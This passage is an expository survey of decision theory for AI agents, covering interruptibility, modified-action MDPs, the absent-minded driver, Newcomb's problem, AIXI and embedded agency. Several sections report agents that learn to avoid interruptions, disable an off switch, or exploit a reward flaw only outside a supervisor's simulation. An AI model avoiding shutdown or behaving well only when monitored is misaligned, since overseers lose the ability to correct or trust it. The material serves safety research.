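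A reluctance to bypass the person can make even a confident robot wait. The robot with the wrong prior calculated that waiting was worth 0.4 less than acting, so it would wait if it assigned a penalty of more than 0.4 to bypassing the person. But the designer has to ensure that the robot has this reluctance, and the paper accepts that the argument has less force for agents that care little about human preferences.

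### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

So far, the robot has decided whether to allow an override. An agent that learns by trial and error may also experience many overrides during training and learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If each trip counts as one step, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designer wanted it to bring in boxes.

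Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. Their proof compares two learning rules in an MDP with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can get a reward of 1 by moving to the second state, or 0.9 by staying. In the second, it can get 1 by moving back. Without interruptions, moving back and forth has a value of 2, compared with 1.8 for staying in the first state.

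Now suppose a supervisor interrupts the agent at least half the time in the second state and forces it to take an action that earns 0. Moving there is then worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions stays in the first state, where the supervisor never interrupts it.

Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because its update uses the estimate for the best action in the next state, even if the supervisor forced a different one. Sarsa, a related rule, uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next, even if the supervisor forced it. Its estimates therefore include the effect of interruptions, and it learns to stay in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

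The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the supervisor can't interrupt it every time from the start. The probability of interruption may approach 1, but only slowly. Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment can be modified to ignore interruptions in a slightly weaker sense. They leave open whether the same is easy for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as the basic update for language models does.

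*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Q-learning's approach "ignorance" and that of assistance games "uncertainty". The robot in the off-switch game takes a press as evidence that its action was bad, while a Q-learner doesn't draw that conclusion and will try the same action again. The Q-learner's behavior is useful if the reward is correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assume, but it means that interruptions can't correct a wrong reward.

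### Modified-action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP to cover overrides in general. A modified-action MDP adds a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this is just the policy's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The function can represent a supervisor, a damaged motor or a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

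In an ordinary MDP, maximizing total reward and solving the Bellman equation lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is not true when something modifies the actions. A method that compares whole policies by the reward they earn takes every modification into account. The Bellman optimality equation doesn't contain $P_A$, so Q-learning finds the policy that would be optimal without modifications.

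Sarsa has two versions. Virtual Sarsa updates its estimates with an action drawn from the policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair, and ignores modifications. Empirical Sarsa updates its estimates with the action that took place. It accounts for later modifications but not the one affecting its current action, and it has no stable solution on some problems.

Langlois and Everitt tested these methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves then became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored these changes to the agent's actions, so they left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which varies the whole policy and favors versions that earn more, took the changes into account, so they avoided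 the whisky but disabled the switch.

The designer can correct the first two methods by recording the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it. The random movement then counts as part of the transition model, so Q-learning accounts for it and avoids the whisky while still ignoring the off switch.

In a third experiment, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in a simulation before the agent acts in reality. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the other task 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

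| Method | Chosen task | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | real | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose the real task and completed it everywhere would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learner may be preferable, because the supervisor can easily see its attempts to exploit the flaw. *Discovering Agents* (2022) represents such overrides in causal diagrams and notes that ignoring them is generally suboptimal for the agent.

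Recording the chosen action let an ordinary transition model include the whisky's effect, but it would not do the same for this supervisor. The whisky's effect depends only on the state and the action the agent chooses there. With the supervisor, the result of acting in reality also depends on what the same policy would do in the simulation, even if the agent never enters the simulation during that run.

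## Forgetful drivers and predicted choices, where the agent is part of its environment

An MDP treats the agent and its environment as separate. This separation fails when a supervisor reacts to the agent's policy itself, when the agent forgets what it has done, when somebody has predicted its choices, or when it runs on a machine inside the world it is trying to change.

### Two exits that look alike

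Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he won't remember passing the first.

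The driver has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always leaving takes him to the disastrous area, and always continuing takes him to the motel. If he instead continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability $p^2$ and home with probability $p(1-p)$. The plan is then worth

$$V(p) = p^2 + 4p(1-p) = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope, $4-6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the plan is worth 4/3. Even flipping a fair coin yields 1.25, more than either fixed rule.

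The theorem that a deterministic policy is always optimal does not apply here, because what the driver sees is not a Markov state. The battery robot with a faulty gauge also saw too little, but it could remember its readings and combine them into a belief state. Piccione and Rubinstein, following work by Isbell from 1957, prove that randomizing at each decision can help only if the agent may face the same decision twice in one run without knowing it, which they call absentmindedness. Randomizing does not help an agent that only forgets something between two decisions it can tell apart.

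### Second thoughts on the highway

Suppose the driver adopts the plan with $p = 2/3$ and comes to an exit. In 100 such drives he would see the first exit 100 times and the second about 67 times, so he gives a probability $\alpha = 0.6$ to being at the first. He now reconsiders his rule, assuming that he will follow the new one for the rest of the trip. At the first exit, a new rule $p$ is worth $4p-3p^2$. At the second, it is worth $p + 4(1-p)$, or $4-3p$. The average is

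$$\alpha\,(4p-3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4-3p),$$

and setting its slope to zero gives

$$p = \frac{7\alpha-3}{6\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ this is 1/3. By this calculation, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. Using 1/3 from the start would have given him an expected payoff of only 1.

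Adopting the new rule also makes the belief that led to it incorrect. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should assign probability 0.75 to being at the first exit, and the formula then gives 1/2. Since $\alpha = 1/(1+p)$, each revision replaces $p$ with $2/3 - p/2$. The sequence runs 2/3, 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and converges to 4/9, the only rule the driver would not want to revise. Its value at the outset is 1.19, which is lower than the fair coin's.

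The conflict is sharper if the driver has no coin to flip. His best fixed plan is then to continue, which is worth 1. At an exit, a driver with this plan considers both positions equally likely, so leaving seems to be worth 2. But if he is someone who leaves at exits, he would have left at the first one, so this must be the first and he should continue.

### Changing one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver's considerations on the road differ from those in the bar but deny that there is any paradox. In the calculation above, a driver at the first exit also changes what he will do at the second. They object that he controls only the exit in front of him, and should take his behavior at the other as given. If he continues there with probability 2/3, his options are:

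| | At the first exit (0.6) | At the second exit (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

(Continuing at the first exit is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 = 2$.) Exiting and continuing have the same expected value, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

The tie is no accident. If the plan is to continue with probability $q$, the advantage of continuing now is

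$$\frac{4-6q}{1+q}.$$

The numerator is the slope of $V$ and the denominator is the number of exits he can expect to see, so the advantage is zero exactly where the plan is best.

Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves described this approach as one of two ways to reason at an exit. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they refuse to treat it as the only correct one. They argue that a driver who changes his action now has some reason to expect that he will do the same when identical circumstances recur. They also insist that a rational agent need not be able to randomize his choices.

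Wei Dai's online post *The Absent-Minded Driver* shows that if the driver can't use a coin to randomize, no rule passes the test of Aumann and colleagues, because a driver who always continues would gain by leaving and one who always leaves would gain by continuing. The test can also accept a poor plan. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, forgetting the first choice before making the second. It earns 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and nothing otherwise. "Always left" passes because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff from 1 to nothing.

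Dai prefers a simpler procedure in which the driver recalculates the best plan at each exit and follows it. This gives a 2/3 probability of continuing without requiring him to estimate where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the best initial plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

A comment under Dai's post points to a related mistake. If the driver lets his belief change along with the rule he is considering, his expected payoff at an exit is

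$$\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p} = \frac{2V(p)}{1+p},$$

which is highest at about $p = 0.53$. This counts a drive past both exits twice, although it pays only once. The driver is maximizing his average payoff per exit seen, while what he takes home is the payoff per drive.

### Bets placed without remembering

The driver's probabilities change on the road even though he learns nothing surprising. To show that this is harmless, *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replaces the driver with a passenger who has no control over the route. At each of the two exits, the car leaves the road with probability 1/2. At the start and at each exit, the passenger can pay \$30 for a ticket that pays \$100 if the car passes both exits.

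At the start, the chance of passing both exits is 1/4, so the ticket is worth \$25 and the passenger should refuse. At an exit, he gives 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, so the chance is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

since a car at the first exit still passes both with probability 1/4 and a car at the second with probability 1/2. He should buy. Buying at every exit is also the better plan in advance, with an average gain of \$5, because he holds two tickets whenever he wins and often only one when he loses.

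Some ways of assigning beliefs work less well with bets on single occasions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent faces a question once, on heads, or twice, on tails, and the agent never remembers an earlier question. Counting occasions gives heads a probability of 1/3. Another rule keeps heads at 1/2 and splits the other half between the two occasions on tails. Piccione and Rubinstein find that rule reasonable too, but note that it can lead to losing bets. If the agent is offered a bet on each occasion that pays \$1.10 on heads and loses \$1 on tails, this belief leads it to accept every time. On tails it accepts twice and loses \$2, so it loses \$0.45 on average.

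Philosophers call this disagreement the Sleeping Beauty problem, and the two sides are known as "thirders" and "halvers". Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) report in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that either belief can support good decisions if the agent combines it with the right decision theory. In the example, a halver who recognizes that accepting now means accepting every time would count the loss on tails as \$2 and refuse.

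### Machines that forget

Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons to worry about memory even in machines that have plenty of it. Privacy rules may forbid an assistant in a car from storing what it has learned about the human driver, so it has to judge the driver afresh each time it takes over. Many copies of one program may run on different devices without sharing what they observe. Another agent may also test the program in a simulation, which the copy in the real world won't remember.

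Copies of an agent can need to randomize, just as the forgetful driver does. Suppose a recommender runs on thousands of phones that cannot communicate for a day, and its designers want to learn which content works. With a deterministic rule, every phone would show the same content and the designers would learn little.

Finding the best plan can also be much harder for an agent that forgets. The driver's $V(p)$ is a polynomial because he may use the same probability more than once in a drive. Tewolde and colleagues prove that maximizing such polynomials is NP-hard, even when the agent has only one kind of decision and each run is at most three steps long. No known method for NP-hard problems stays fast as the problems grow, whereas an agent with perfect recall can find its best plan in polynomial time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that the difficulty extends beyond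 contrived cases, because a decision problem of this kind can represent any polynomial over sets of probabilities.

One response is to look for a plan that passes the one-change-at-a-time test, even if it may not be the best plan. When beliefs count occasions, the plans that pass are exactly the points where the polynomial meets the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Gradient methods can search for such points, but may end at one like "always left".

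### Newcomb's problem

The driver's plan affects him twice because he acts twice, but a plan can also have two effects when the agent acts only once, if somebody has predicted the act. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces an open box containing \$1,000 and a closed one. It can take only the closed box or take both. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever the agent chooses.

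| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

The argument for taking one box uses the probability of each column given the choice. The expected amounts are

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

for the closed box and

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

for both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the higher expectation of this kind. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly so good, since one box comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%.

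The argument for taking both compares the rows one column at a time. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and the agent can't change that now. Whatever probability $x$ the agent gives to the box being full, taking only that box is worth $1{,}000{,}000x$ and taking both is worth \$1,000 more. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both in either case. Under causal decision theory, an action's value depends on what it causes, so taking both is better. On this view, the 990,000 measures how welcome the news of one's own choice would be as evidence of what the predictor did earlier.

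Defenders of taking only the closed box answer that people who take both boxes nearly always leave with \$1,000, while those who take one nearly always leave with \$1 million. Defenders of taking both accept this but deny that it makes taking one box the better choice. They argue that the predictor rewards a disposition to take one box, and that the boxes' contents are already fixed by the time of the choice. Nearly everyone who takes both faces an empty closed box, so they leave with \$1,000 more than if they had taken only that box.

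### An act or a policy

Much of this dispute disappears if the agent chooses a policy before the prediction is made. Suppose a programmer writes the agent's program, and the predictor then reads it. The program causally affects what goes into the box, so causal decision theory also recommends a program that takes one box. The remaining dispute is over what an agent should do once the box is closed, if it can still depart from that program.

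Suppose the policy takes one box with probability $q$, and the predictor fills the closed box with the same probability, using a separate random draw. The policy is worth

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. With the contents held fixed, taking both is better by \$1,000 at every $q$. For the absent-minded driver, holding everything else fixed reconciled the act with the best plan. Here it sets them against each other.

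*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes both kinds of problem in one format. The agent has a policy $\pi_0$, and parts of the environment, called dependants, have policies that are functions of it:

$$\pi_j = F_j(\pi_0).$$

A dependant may be a prediction of the agent or another agent. "CDT" in the title stands for causal decision theory, and "anthropics" concerns what an agent should believe about its own place in the world.

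An agent's beliefs about whether it is the real agent or a copy can change what causal reasoning recommends. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact copy of the agent and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. An agent that cannot tell whether it is the copy might give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is the copy, taking one box causes \$1,000,000 to go into the real agent's box. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses \$1,000. Holding the other's choice fixed, taking one box gains \$499,500 on average, so a causal reasoner takes one box, provided that the copy cares about the real agent's money. The argument does not apply to a predictor that relies on, say, a questionnaire, because then there is no copy that the agent could be.

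Under Dai's own theory, updateless decision theory, the agent doesn't need to work out where it is. It picks the policy that is best as judged from the outset and carries it out, so it continues with probability 2/3 on the highway and takes one box from the predictor. Dai concedes that the theory gives no account of what an agent should believe at the first exit, since it never uses the probability of being there.

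### What a learner settles on

Trial-and-error learning can favor a particular decision theory even though the agent doesn't start with one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-learning agents, such as Q-learners, in environments where rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy. Their central concept is the ratifiable policy, which chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy.

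A value-learning agent provably cannot converge to a policy that is not ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the agent plays repeatedly and the predictor again fills the box with probability $q$ before the agent acts. If the policy stayed at some fixed $q$, the agent's value estimates would approach $1{,}000{,}000q$ for taking one box and \$1,000 more for taking both, so the agent would shift toward taking both. The only policy it can settle on is therefore to take both, which earns about \$1,000 a round, while always taking one box would earn \$1,000,000.

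The result depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts the action actually drawn 99% of the time, including in the agent's random trials, taking one box earns an average of 990,000 and taking both earns 11,000, so the same learner takes one box. An evolution strategy like the one Langlois and Everitt tested would favor one box in either version, because it compares whole policies.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveler chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where the traveler is predicted to go. Suppose surviving is worth 1, dying is worth 0, and Death chooses Damascus with the same probability $q$ as the traveler's policy. Going to Damascus is then worth $1-q$, and going to Aleppo is worth $q$. Only $q = 1/2$ is ratifiable. A learner that takes the action with the higher estimated value 95% of the time can't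 stay at 1/2, because as soon as it favors one city, the other becomes the better choice.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it and so cannot converge at all. Q-learning has a fixed target in an ordinary finite MDP, whereas here the target moves each time the policy changes.

### AIXI and the programs it considers

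So far the agent's policy has leaked into its environment through a second decision or a prediction. A physical agent is inside its environment altogether. The most ambitious theory of a general learning agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, leaves this out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at time $k$ of a run that ends at time $m$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

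The last sum ranges over computer programs $q$, each of which is a candidate environment. When a universal computer $U$ runs $q$, the program takes in the agent's actions and returns observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. The sum includes only programs consistent with what has already happened. The rest of the formula is the same kind of lookahead as in the Bellman equation.

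AIXI therefore doesn't need a designer to supply a transition model. It assumes only that some program describes the environment, and under certain conditions it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is not itself computable, because no computer can calculate its predictions exactly. If one could, a program could run that calculation, find which of two observations AIXI gives the higher probability, and produce the other. This program would be one of AIXI's candidates, so AIXI would eventually have to learn to predict it, yet its predictions would be wrong every time, which is a contradiction. Since all the candidates are programs, they include neither AIXI nor any world that contains it.

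A simplified AIXI that runs on a real computer is still built on a separation between agent and environment. Its candidate programs take actions as inputs, and the later maxima in the formula rest on the assumption that the same agent will still be choosing. If the battery robot could reach its own computer with its gripper and damage it, a candidate program could represent the damage as a long run of zero rewards, but not as a change in how the robot chooses.

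In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a definition of intelligence that doesn't separate the agent from its environment. In their framework, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its memory and speed. The designer chooses only the initial program, and the best program of a given length is the one that leads to the highest expected utility when placed in the environment. This extends bounded optimality, which compared programs on a given machine but treated the machine as separate from the world. The definition specifies which program is best, but not how the program should reason about itself once it is running.

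### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how an agent reasons when it is part of its environment. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller, with Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she acts on. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy is made of the same parts as her world and is smaller than it, so she cannot store a complete model of it. Her action is also a fact about that world. To maximize anything, she needs to know what would follow from actions she won't take, but an accurate model of herself may rule those actions out.

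A choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill is enough to cause trouble. If Emmy knows that she will take the \$10, then taking the \$5 has probability 0, and the expected value given that action is 0 divided by 0. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice pays. If it finds a proof that the \$5 pays more, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Consider the statement

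> $P$: if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0.

If $P$ has a proof short enough to find, the agent finds it and takes the \$5. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if one can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", one can prove $P$. Given enough time, the agent therefore proves $P$ and takes the \$5.

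The agent can't correct the mistake by thinking more, because its own choice makes the proof valid. By contrast, the battery robot that gave up working after one unlucky rescue could have learned from another trial.

"Embedded Agency" divides its open problems into four groups: how to choose an action, how to model a world larger than the model, how to build a more capable successor that keeps the original goals, and how to prevent parts of an agent from working against the whole.

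### Agents that model themselves

Later work has made some of these problems precise and solved a few under idealized conditions. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers several learning agents that have to predict each other. By a known theorem on repeated games, such agents come close to an equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and gives some probability to the policies the others actually follow. This probability, the "grain of truth", is hard to guarantee because an agent that reasons optimally about a set of policies usually has a policy outside that set, as AIXI does.

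The paper builds on reflective oracles, which answer questions about the probable output of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. A program could ask whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then output the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is false. As in rock-paper-scissors, randomness allows a consistent solution where no deterministic one exists.

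With such an oracle, agents can have beliefs about a set of policies that includes their own. The paper proves that they come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that maximize expected reward may explore too little to reach this result. The construction removes the logical obstacle, but no real computer can run a complete reflective oracle.

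Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, return to AIXI and prove that some of the failures critics had described informally do occur. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence, instead of treating the actions as outside inputs. This includes the agent's behavior in its model, but the model must then make predictions about actions to which it assigns almost no probability, which is Emmy's difficulty with the \$5.

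Another approach is designed for cases where the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that considers a set of possible probability distributions and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the distribution least favorable to it. If one policy has an expected reward of 5 under one distribution and 1 under another, while a second policy has 3 under both, the agent chooses the second. The set can include distributions that depend on the agent's policy, so the method also applies to problems like Newcomb's. The paper's program covers only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as a repeated choice between levers or boxes.
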